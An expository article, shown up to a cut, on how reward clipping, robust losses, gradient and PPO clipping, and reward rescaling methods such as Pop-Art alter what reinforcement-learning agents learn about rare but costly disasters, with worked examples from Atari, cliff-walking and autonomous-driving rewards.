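# How reward clipping and robust losses change what agents learn about rare disasters

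## Returns, averages and a gamble with a rare disaster

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be positive, zero or negative. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to raise the average total reward. Engineers usually modify the numbers used in training to keep it stable. They clip rewards to a fixed interval, limit the size of errors, compress the quantities that a neural network has to predict, or use estimators that outliers can shift only a little. These methods can also change what the agent learns about a rare disaster, meaning an unlikely outcome with a loss so large that it changes which action has the higher average reward.

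### Rewards, returns and values

A return is the total reward an agent collects from a given moment on, usually with a discount on later rewards:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because outcomes are partly random, the same state can lead to many different returns. The value of a state is the average of these returns, and the value of an action in a state is the average return after taking that action there. Two actions with the same average return therefore have the same value, even if one of them occasionally leads to disaster.

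The agent has to estimate values from experience. The simplest version of temporal-difference learning, TD(0), keeps an estimate V(s) for every state s. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket is the TD error: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current estimate. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the idea with a drive home, counting minutes as the reward. A driver leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35. The new total is 40, so the TD error is 10. With α = ½ the estimate for leaving the office rises from 30 to 35, long before the driver gets home.

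Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* that these estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 under suitable conditions. They also stress that the size of a single update is unbounded, since it grows in proportion to the TD error.

Other agents adjust the policy directly. For each action taken they compute an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than a baseline, usually the estimated value of the state. The policy update then follows the direction that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common estimator:

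average of A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

### A loss function selects a statistic

A network that estimates values learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its estimates are from the observed targets. If the targets vary at random, no single estimate fits them all, and the loss determines which estimate the network learns.

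The five returns 1, 1, 1, 1 and −14 have a mean of −2 and a median of 1. An estimate of −2 has squared errors of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 144, which sum to 180, while the squared errors for an estimate of 1 sum to 225. The sum of absolute errors is lower for the estimate of 1, at 15 compared with 24 for −2. If the −14 were −1,400, the mean would fall to −279.2 but the median would still be 1.

The general rule for squared error follows from a short expansion. For an estimate y of a random outcome Y,

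E[(y − Y)²] = (E[Y] − y)² + Var(Y)

The variance does not depend on y, so the expected squared error is smallest at y = E[Y], the mean. With absolute error, raising the estimate slightly increases the error by the same small amount for every outcome below it and reduces the error by that amount for every outcome above it. These changes balance when half the probability lies on each side of the estimate, regardless of how far away the outcomes are, so the expected absolute error is smallest at the median.

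The TD(0) update is a gradient step on half the squared TD error, with the target held fixed. If the agent used only the sign of the error and moved its estimate up or down by a constant amount, the estimate in a one-step problem would settle around the median return rather than the mean.

The gap between the mean and the median can mislead people who do not expect it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored several forecasters. One knew the true mean for each day, and another always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant forecaster had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Occasional large values had raised the mean to more than twice the median, and absolute error favours forecasts of the median. For some statistics, no loss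 function makes the true value the best forecast on average. Gneiting's example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

### The test gamble

Consider an agent with a single choice. The risky action pays +1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001. The safe action always pays +0.5. The episode then ends, so the payoff is the whole return. The mean of the risky action is

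0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −9.001

and its median is +1. An agent that learns means compares −9.001 with 0.5 and chooses the safe action. An agent that learns medians compares 1 with 0.5 and chooses the risky one, and it would do the same if the disaster cost a billion.

The two actions would have equal means if the bad outcome paid −499. The actual disaster is about twenty times as bad, so a training technique would have to shrink it by roughly that factor before the choice changed. If the disaster kept its full size, its probability would have to fall to one in 20,000 for the means to be equal.

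Even without clipping, this mean is hard to learn. Suppose a TD(0) agent with α = 0.01 currently estimates the risky action at +1. A disaster produces a TD error of −10,001 and drops the estimate to about −99. Each ordinary payoff then moves the estimate one hundredth of the remaining distance back to +1, so it is above 0.5 again after roughly 530 of them. Because disasters occur only once in a thousand tries on average, the estimate is wrongly above 0.5 more than half the time, even though its long-run average is −9.001. A step size that shrinks as data accumulate fixes this, but slowly. The payoff has a standard deviation of about 316, so an average over 1,000 tries has a standard error of about 10, which is about as large as the difference between the two actions.

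The policy update is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the policy chooses each action half the time and the baseline is correct, at −4.25. An ordinary risky payoff then has an advantage of +5.25, and a disaster has an advantage of about −9,996. Over 1,000 risky tries with one disaster, 999 small updates favour the risky action with a combined weight of 5,245, and a single update of 9,996 opposes it. Learning to avoid the risky action therefore depends on that one update keeping most of its size.

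So for any method that limits large numbers, we need to work out which statistic it makes the agent learn and whether that statistic is above or below 0.5 for the risky action.

### Why practitioners limit large numbers

One reason is that reward scales differ enormously between tasks. In the Atari game Pong, every reward lies between −1 and 1, whereas eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) trained a standard agent on 57 Atari games with the original scores and found that the typical length of its gradients varied between games by a factor of more than a million. With any single step size, updates would be far too small in some games and far too large in others. For this reason, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) clipped rewards when training the deep Q-network (DQN), the agent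 they introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The same problem arises when several tasks share a value function. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with a squared-error loss, tasks with larger rewards produce larger TD errors and gradients, which can dominate the shared function.

The other reason is that one huge error can damage many predictions. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so a large update for one state alters the predictions for all the others, whereas a bad update to a table of values spoils only one entry. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this with a small network that had to learn integers between 0 and 1,023, except that every thousandth target was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent worked best with a very small step size, which avoided harmful jumps at the outliers but hardly reduced the error between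 them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that policy updates can also become too aggressive when advantages are extremely large.

Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained controllers to swing a simulated two-link pendulum upright and hold it there. When the reward included a penalty on squared speed, rare fast movements produced extreme returns. The value network's mean squared error reached 2.65 × 10⁷, and the best controller balanced the pendulum for 0.018 seconds. Capping the penalty term alone cut the error to about 1,000 and raised the balancing time to 5.72 seconds.

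The cap did no important harm in that experiment because the task did not need the speed penalty. A controller trained without the penalty balanced for 6.87 seconds. In other tasks, the largest penalties come from the events the agent should avoid. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) studies power grids under threat of wildfire, where penalties are orders of magnitude larger on steps with line failures than on ordinary steps. Its training procedure rescales the rewards of every episode to zero mean and unit variance, also for stability, and uses the raw rewards only for evaluation. The optimiser cannot distinguish a large number produced by an artefact of the reward formula from one produced by a failed power line.

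### Where a limit can act

The word "clipping" covers several operations, and they treat the disaster in the test gamble quite differently.

| Quantity | Limit | Effect on the −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A reward outside an interval such as −1 to 1 becomes the nearest end of the interval | Enters learning as −1 |
| TD error | An error larger than a threshold κ counts as κ in the update | Moves the estimate only as far as an error of size κ |
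| Gradient | A gradient vector longer than λ shrinks to length λ | Moves the weights only as far as a gradient of length λ |
| Policy ratio in PPO | The objective gives no credit for moving an action's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value | Keeps its full size in the advantage; the limit applies to the step, not the reward |
| Value range | Estimates or targets stay within fixed bounds | Counts as the lower bound if it lies below it |
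| Whole return | A return above a cap C becomes C | Unchanged |

The last row has the opposite effect to the first. To train cautious agents, *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each return R with min(R, C), which reduces only good outcomes, those with returns above C. A program can also use several limits at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists value-function clipping and gradient clipping among the components that accompany the ratio clip in Schulman and colleagues' proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

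That ratio clip is the one most easily confused with reward clipping. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates, and tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one. It maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

with ε typically 0.2. At the start of each round ρ is 1, and the clipped objective agrees with the unclipped one to first order, so an advantage of −9,996 enters in full. Once the action's probability has fallen by a fifth, a further fall brings no gain. Even this is a limit on the incentive and not on the ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the step.

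The size of a disaster can still indirectly stop affecting what the agent learns here. If batches are small, most contain no disaster and raise the probability of the risky action. If the optimiser also keeps updating on each batch until it reaches the edge of the clipping range, the rare batch with a disaster lowers that probability by only about a fifth, however large the disaster, and an ordinary batch can raise it by at least as much. Large batches or small steps avoid the problem.

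Gradient clipping has a more direct effect on what the agent learns. The average of clipped gradients is in general different from the clipped average gradient, and *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) traces an unavoidable bias to this difference. Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, work out a case with the same form as the test gamble, in which the noise takes one large value with small probability and a small value of opposite sign otherwise. With a fixed threshold, learning converges to the wrong point. For the risky action and λ = 100, the estimate V comes to rest where the upward and downward updates balance:

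0.999 × (1 − V) = 0.001 × 100

This gives V ≈ 0.90 instead of the correct −9.001. Because the estimate is above 0.5, the agent takes the gamble. When the agent learns a single number, clipping the gradient is the same as clipping the TD error, but in a network they differ because the length of the gradient also depends on the weights.

Such a bias can take a long time to show up in the results. Suvorikova and colleagues also trained click-prediction models on a log of 12.4 million page impressions, in which a few records carried very large weights. The clipped method's error (the 95th percentile over repeated runs) was 0.79 times that of the unclipped method after about 4 million training samples, but 1.89 times after 34 million. Clipping reduced the noise, which mattered most early in training. The shifted target became the main source of error only after the noise had averaged out.

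## Reward clipping and reward rescaling

Reward clipping replaces each reward r by

clip(r, −1, 1) = max(−1, min(1, r))

before the agent learns from it. The practice entered deep reinforcement learning with DQN, although Mnih and colleagues used a slightly different rule. They set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. Atari scores change by whole points, so the two rules give the same numbers there. With fractional rewards they differ: 0.5 stays at 0.5 under the first rule and becomes 1 under the second. Mnih and colleagues changed the rewards only during training and measured performance on the real scores. They also warned that the agent might play worse because it could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

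Clipping is still in use. Castro's *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) lists it among the choices that shape the standard Atari benchmark, and notes that the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1,000 from a reward of 1. According to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), the official Atari code for PPO replaces each reward with its sign, and several popular libraries have PPO implementations that closely match that code. Gymnasium, a library of training environments, has a clipping wrapper that accepts a lower bound, an upper bound or both. PyTorch's *RewardClipping* does the same job but has no bounds by default, so the programmer has to choose them. Setting only an upper bound leaves every loss at full size.

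Some of the strongest Atari agents no longer clip rewards. Dann and Thangarajah (2021) note in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* that Agent57 and other large agents learn from the true rewards and compress the value targets with a square-root function.

### What a clipped agent maximises

When rewards are whole numbers, a clipped return is the discounted count of gains minus the discounted count of losses. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that if no reward is negative, the agent maximises how often rewards arrive rather than their sum. A disaster still counts against the action that caused it, but a single small gain, such as an extra pellet, offsets it.

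In the test gamble, clipping to [−1, 1] gives the risky action an average of

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998

while the safe action keeps its 0.5. The agent gambles, and more training only makes its estimates of the wrong quantity more precise. Under the sign rule the safe payoff also becomes 1, so the agent plays safe by a margin of 0.002. This is luck. If the safe action paid 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its true average would still be 0.5 and both rules would favour the gamble.

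A wider clipping interval helps only if its floor is below −499, the bad payoff at which the two actions break even. For a one-in-a-million disaster, the floor would have to be below about −500,000. Whoever sets the floor therefore needs a rough idea of how rare the worst event is.

Clipping acts on each step separately, so its effect also depends on how a task spreads out its losses. A loss of 10,000 that arrives as one point on each of 10,000 steps is unchanged. A disaster can also end the episode early with no negative reward, in which case the agent loses the future reward it would have collected. Clipping limits this loss too. At γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step have a discounted sum of at most 100, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all of it lowers an action's value by at most 0.1.

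### The evidence from Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 games with and without clipping. In the unclipped runs, they rescaled the value targets with Pop-Art, a method explained in the next part of this section. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost and eating a pellet both give a reward of 1 after clipping, and the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets. The unclipped agent hunted ghosts and scored 4,964 on average, compared with 2,711 for the clipped agent. In Centipede, the unclipped agent scored nine times as much as the clipped one.

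The unclipped agent did worse in other games. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level, whereas the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. This second strategy was safer and earned more over a whole game, 8,339 points against 4,870. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which kept both agents from looking more than about a dozen seconds ahead.

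The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference +34%, on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is that of a human tester. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the unclipped agent also had no limit on its TD errors.

Later results were more favourable to clipping. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) trained a stronger agent, R2D2, for a billion frames per game and compared several ways of handling reward scale. Clipping produced the best aggregate scores, with a clear lead in the mean, though they ran only one seed per game. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, a policy that pursued clipped rewards could end with the higher total score, so the benefit of hunting ghosts depends on the agent. They attribute this to the design of many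 Atari games, in which collecting lots of rewards of any size leads to a high score. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for PPO, whose scores fell sharply without clipping. Stabilising techniques from DreamerV3 recovered most of the loss, but scores remained slightly below those with plain clipping.

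How much of this benefit comes from counting rewards, and how much from putting games on a common scale? Hessel and colleagues trained a single network on all 57 games, using an agent called IMPALA:

| Agent | Median score, clipped rewards | Median score, true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

The agent learned nothing in at least half the games when reward scale was not controlled. Clipping made hardly any difference once Pop-Art was used. In this setting, nearly all of the benefit of clipping came from putting rewards on a common scale, which a method that preserves the size of rewards can also do.

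We can learn little about rare disasters from these averages, because most of the games contain none. A few games are more informative. Dann and Thangarajah note that in Bowling, clipping gives a strike the same reward as knocking down one pin. Van Hasselt and colleagues' clipped agent scored 68 in that game and their unclipped agent scored 102, compared with 161 for the human tester.

Skiing gives large negative rewards on every step, and clipping turns each of them into −1. Schaul and colleagues list Skiing and Bowling as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. Yet in the earlier experiments, the clipped agent scored higher in Skiing (−9,022) than the unclipped one (−13,585). Schaul and colleagues found that removing the clip restored the right objective, but the agent still had trouble learning it. A value network starts with predictions near zero, and in Skiing the average prediction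 could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When they started the network's output at the average return instead, the agent passed human level in under two billion frames.

Asterix comes closest to the test gamble. The game's score counter has six digits and returns to zero at 1,000,000, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000 on a single step. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. After clipping, the reset gives a reward of only −1, which the next positive reward cancels, so an agent trained on clipped rewards has no incentive to stop. Only strong players reach the reset. Both of van Hasselt and colleagues' agents averaged less than 20,000 points in Asterix, so an evaluation of those agents would have missed the problem.

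### Linear rescaling

Dividing every reward in a task by the same positive constant also brings tasks onto a common scale, and it preserves the ranking of policies because it scales every return by the same factor. Dividing by 316, the standard deviation of the risky payoff, gives the risky action an average of −0.0285 and the safe action an average of 0.0016, so the safe action still has the higher average.

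Subtracting a constant from the value targets is harmless if the algorithm adds it back to the predictions. Subtracting it from each reward can change the best policy when episodes vary in length, because the agent then gains or loses that amount for every extra step the episode lasts.

The right constant is rarely known in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate it during training. Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets", does this for the value targets. The network produces a normalised prediction n(s), and the value estimate is

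V(s) = σ n(s) + μ

For each target Y, the algorithm updates a running mean and a running mean square:

μ ← (1 − β) μ + β Y

ν ← (1 − β) ν + β Y²

It sets σ² = ν − μ² and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ. A change of μ and σ would by itself shift the value estimates of all states. To prevent this, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b whenever the statistics move to μ′ and σ′:

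w′ = (σ/σ′) w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Every V(s) then stays exactly where it was until the network learns from the new target.

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalised target never exceeds √((1 − β)/β) in size, whatever the data. At β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100. Unlike clipping, this limit does not bias the average in the simplest case, where the agent learns only the number b. The update to b is α(Y − V)/σ. Converting this back to the scale of the value estimate means multiplying by σ, which gives α(Y − V), the ordinary TD(0) step. The estimate for the risky action therefore still settles around −9.001.

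For deep networks, Van Hasselt and colleagues show that Pop-Art is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with the updates to all layers below the last divided by σ². Because σ jumps before the network learns from an outlier, the outlier changes those shared layers relatively little.

On the regression task with the rare target of 65,535, Pop-Art could use a step size ten times larger than standard gradient descent and learned the ordinary targets much better. Rescaling without adjusting the last layer gave high errors after each outlier, because every change of scale disturbed the other predictions. This task is easier than the test gamble in one respect, because the outlier had its own input, a row of sixteen ones, so the network could learn to predict it, while an agent in the gamble can't tell in advance which payoff the risky action will bring.

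Schaul and colleagues' return-based scaling leaves the targets alone and divides the TD error by

σ = √( Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²] )

Here R is the reward on a step and G is the return. The discount factor has nonzero variance because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. The algorithm estimates these quantities from all the data the agent has seen, so σ changes slowly. Dividing every error by the same σ does not move the point at which the errors average zero, so the agent still learns the mean.

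A safeguard against enormous updates weakens this guarantee. Because a first huge reward could cause such an update, the method uses the spread of the current batch whenever it exceeds the long-run σ. Schaul and colleagues report that the batch spread is usually smaller and has no effect, but it would be larger when a very rare disaster occurs. In a one-step task with B samples per batch, a disaster of probability p would keep only about √(pB) of its weight when pB is below 1. With 2,560 steps per batch, as in their experiments, a one-in-a-million disaster would keep about 5%.

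In Asterix, return-based scaling benefited from its slowly changing statistics. Schaul and colleagues tested it and Pop-Art on an agent with ten value outputs, which covered clipped and true rewards at five discount factors. Return-based scaling kept the size of the losses steady through massive swings in score. Pop-Art, which follows recent targets, changed its scale abruptly, and its performance collapsed repeatedly. Schaul and colleagues had not tuned Pop-Art's settings, so a β that changed the scale more slowly might have helped.

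An agent may also fail to learn the order of policies even when rescaling preserves it. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, which begins as Pong and, once the player has scored ten points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art made no real progress beyond the Pong stage, probably because the first Atlantis rewards raised σ so much that the Pong rewards almost vanished from the updates. A rare disaster could do the same to everyday rewards. After division by 316, for example, payoffs of 1 and 0.5 differ by less than 0.002.

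Their own method, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into several parts, each between −1 and 1. It fills a series of buckets with widths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent learns a separate value for the filled fraction of each bucket, which is negative for losses. The −10,000 in the test gamble fills thirteen buckets completely and 22% of the fourteenth. The weighted sum of the parts recovers the gamble's average of −9.001 exactly. However, a small error in one part can move the total by several points, because the risky action averages −0.001 or closer to zero in each of the larger buckets, and the agent multiplies that average by the bucket's width, which is as much as 8,192. In Ponglantis and another game with rapidly growing rewards, Spectral DQN got much further than Pop-Art. On six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat both comparison methods in three and lost to one of them in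 one.

### Dividing by a running standard deviation, then clipping

PPO programs for robot control often combine the two approaches. The normalising wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, processes each reward r as follows:

1. It updates a running discounted sum, S ← γS + r, which restarts at zero after each episode.
2. It updates the running variance of S.
3. It divides r by the standard deviation of S, without subtracting a mean.
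4. It clips the result, by default to [−10, 10].

An ICLR Blog Track post reports that the division can affect performance significantly, but finds no clear evidence that the final clip helps. The clip does matter for rare disasters, and a short calculation shows how much it removes.

Suppose a disaster costs L, has probability p and ends the episode, and all other payoffs are small by comparison. The variance is then roughly pL², and the standard deviation is L√p. After division, the disaster has size

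L / (L√p) = 1/√p

which no longer depends on L. If p is below 0.01, this is more than 10 and the clip reduces it to 10. The fraction of its weight that the disaster keeps is therefore

10 / (1/√p) = 10√p

At p = 0.001 this is 32%, so the loss of 10,000 counts as about 3,160. The risky action then appears to average −2.2, and the agent still makes the right choice. In the table below, the disaster becomes rarer and proportionally larger, so the true average of the risky action stays near −9.

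| Probability of disaster | Loss | Weight kept | Average the agent learns | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | about 100% | −9.0 | Safe |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | −2.2 | Safe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.0 | Safe |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 3.2% | 0.7 | Risky |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million | 1% | 0.9 | Risky |

The choice flips at a probability of about one in 40,000. If the disaster were ten times worse at the same probability, its clipped size would also be ten times larger, because the standard deviation grows with it. In this respect the method is much better than a fixed clip to [−1, 1], under which the size of the loss has no effect.

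The standard deviation also depends on what the agent does. If the risky action supplies a fraction q of the data used to compute it, clipping leaves the disaster with 10√(qp) of its weight. In the original gamble, the clipped loss stays above the necessary 499 only while q is above about 2.5%. Once an agent has mostly learned to avoid the risky action, clipping can therefore shrink the few remaining disasters so much that the action starts to look attractive again. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the running statistics discount early data.

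Clipping removes less of a disaster's loss if the episode continues for many steps afterward, because the loss stays in the running sum S and increases its standard deviation by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is about 7 at γ = 0.99. A disaster with a probability of 0.001 per step is then not clipped, and a one-in-a-million disaster keeps about 7% of its weight instead of 1%. Stable-Baselines3 lets the user change the limit of 10. To avoid clipping a disaster that ends the episode, the limit would have to be at least 1/√p, or 1,000 for a one-in-a-million event.

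## Whether an agent needs to know how bad a disaster is

*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) gives a reason to doubt an assumption behind the case against clipping so far, that the size of a loss is worth learning. Its example is Cliff World, a grid in which the agent walks from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping over the edge brings a far larger penalty and sends the agent back to the start. To act well, the agent only has to learn that stepping over the edge is worse than stepping along it, not exactly how much worse.

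A network trained with squared error still uses much of its capacity to fit that loss, because large errors dominate its training. If the network can't fit every value, it will fit the edge and be less accurate on ordinary squares, where an error of one or two points can send the agent the wrong way.

This example does not quite support clipping rewards, because the loss function that Patterson and colleagues propose, which did much better than squared error on this grid, still leads to the true average return when every state has its own estimate. But it is the best available reason to think that an agent can do without knowing how bad a disaster is. It depends on three features of the grid: an identifiable action is certain to cause the fall, a better action is always available, and the agent never has to weigh the fall against another disaster or an ordinary penalty.

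### When the fall is certain

Suppose the goal is 13 steps away along the edge. Falling and starting again is worse than walking on, whether the reward for falling is −1 or −1,000,000, so clipping it to −1 doesn't change which option is better. This works only because the agent has to start again. If a fall ended the episode, an agent trained on clipped rewards would jump immediately, for a return of −1 instead of −13. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with four states, in which each step has a reward of −1 and the unsafe state is closer than the goal. The best policy goes straight to the unsafe state if the penalty there is 1, but goes to the goal if the penalty is above 2.

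*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the ranking argument for systems without randomness. A state is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever. Suppose that leaving the viable states always leads to failure within a bounded time. Then there is a finite penalty above which the best policy never leaves them, and raising the penalty further doesn't change the policy.

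The exact loss therefore doesn't matter as long as the penalty for failure exceeds a threshold, but that threshold can be far above 1. In one example, a simulated satellite has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it is near the right height, regardless of its speed. With a penalty of 1, some states where failure was inevitable had higher values than some where it was avoidable. Correcting this took a penalty of 111. The threshold also grows exponentially with the delay between the point of no return and the failure, because discounting shrinks the penalty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a delay of 100 steps multiplies the threshold by about 38,000.

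### A slippery cliff

Now suppose the edge is slippery. An agent that walks along it falls with probability p, at a loss of D. A detour avoids the risk but takes k extra steps, each of which costs 1. The detour pays only if

pD > k

The table uses a two-step detour. It omits the steps wasted when the agent falls, which would add at most about 0.13 to the expected losses.

| Chance of falling | Loss | Expected loss | Better route | Expected loss after clipping | Clipped agent's route |
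|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | Edge | 0.01 | Edge |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | Detour | 0.01 | Edge |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | Edge | 0.001 | Edge |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | Detour | 0.001 | Edge |

A fall is worse than an extra step in every row, but the better route varies. The agent can no longer choose a route just by ranking the outcomes, because it has to multiply the loss by its probability and compare the result with k. Clipping reduces the loss to 1, so its expected value can't exceed 1 and the penalty alone never justifies even a one-step detour.

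The agent still doesn't need to know the exact loss. At p = 0.001, any loss above 2,000 makes the two-step detour worthwhile, just as any loss above 499 is enough to decide the test gamble.

Often no route is completely safe. If the detour has its own chance of a fall, p′, the condition becomes (p − p′)D > k. What matters is how much the agent's choice changes the risk, and if the change is small, the loss has to be large to affect the decision. Nangue Tasse and colleagues build this into a formula for a penalty that makes the agent minimise its chance of disaster, whatever the other rewards in the task:

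penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the longest expected time to finish from any state under any policy that finishes. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe finish, and it is 1 in a fully deterministic task. If the cliff task has only two routes, which take at most 15 steps and differ in risk by 0.001, the formula gives 15,000 for ordinary rewards between −1 and 0. This is more than the 2,000 required for the two-step detour because the formula must also hold for less favourable rewards.

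Minimising the chance of disaster also differs from maximising the average return, because an agent that only minimised that chance would accept a very long detour to remove a tiny risk. In a small grid with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, large penalties slowed learning, while small penalties led to more deaths.

### Disasters of different sizes

An agent may also have to choose between two bad outcomes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a published reward function for driving through crowds that gives a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s. Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] reduces both penalties to 1.

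Suppose braking leads to the slow collision 5% of the time and swerving leads to the fast one 1% of the time. The expected losses are 75 for braking and 1,005 for swerving, so the agent should brake. Clipping gives every collision a loss of 1, however severe it is, so the expected losses become 0.05 and 0.01 and the agent swerves. It learns to minimise the number of collisions instead of the harm they do.

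### Crash rates implied by driving rewards

Knox and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to find out how much risk published driving rewards accept. They compared three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. If the parked trip has a return between the other two, there is some success probability s at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

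G(parked) = s · G(success) + (1 − s) · G(crash)

For example, with returns of −5, 10 and −10, s is 0.25, so the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on almost three trips out of four.

They examined ten published reward functions in detail, nine of which allowed the comparison. Seven gave a higher return to crashing halfway than to staying parked, though one of these came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The other two gave a higher return to staying parked than to a certain crash, but still gave a higher return to driving when crashes were very frequent. Even the strictest of the nine gave a higher return to driving than to staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These figures depend on assumptions about route length and driving speed, but only an enormous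 error in them would change the conclusion.

One of the two more cautious functions, for crossing intersections, shows how clipping makes matters worse. It gives 1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A car that waits for the full 20 seconds, or 100 steps, therefore loses 1. Ignoring the short time spent crossing, a car with collision probability q does better to cross if

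(1 − q) − 10q > −1

which holds for any q below about 18%. After clipping, the −10 becomes −1 and the condition becomes 1 − 2q > −1. The car then does better to cross unless a collision is certain.

### If the penalty was arbitrary to begin with

One reply is that these numbers never carried much information. Three of the ten reward functions subtract 10 for a collision. Another subtracts 50, the same as for running out of time, and another subtracts 100 both for hitting a pedestrian and for driving onto the sidewalk. When Knox and colleagues asked about the design process, all eight groups that answered had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving*, published later, in 2024, found that the design phase still gets too little attention.

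Clipping can do harm because the trade-off between crashes and other costs matters. Under any crash penalty, the agent will accept some rate of crashes, even if nobody chose that rate deliberately, and clipping the penalty usually raises it. Designers can sometimes base the penalty on a published estimate instead. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which values a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. A designer who measures every reward in dollars can use this figure to decide how long a detour is worth taking to avoid that risk.

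Low penalties are easier to justify early in training, when an agent that still drives badly may learn not to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, which a fixed clip would prevent.

### Hard constraints and separate costs

The stronger reply is that the reward doesn't have to encode how bad a disaster is. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) starts from the difficulty of encoding it there. If ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1 and the designer wants an accident probability of at most p, the accident penalty r must be much larger than 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, the penalty has to exceed a billion, which makes the returns extremely noisy, and the agent would see an accident only once in a billion trips.

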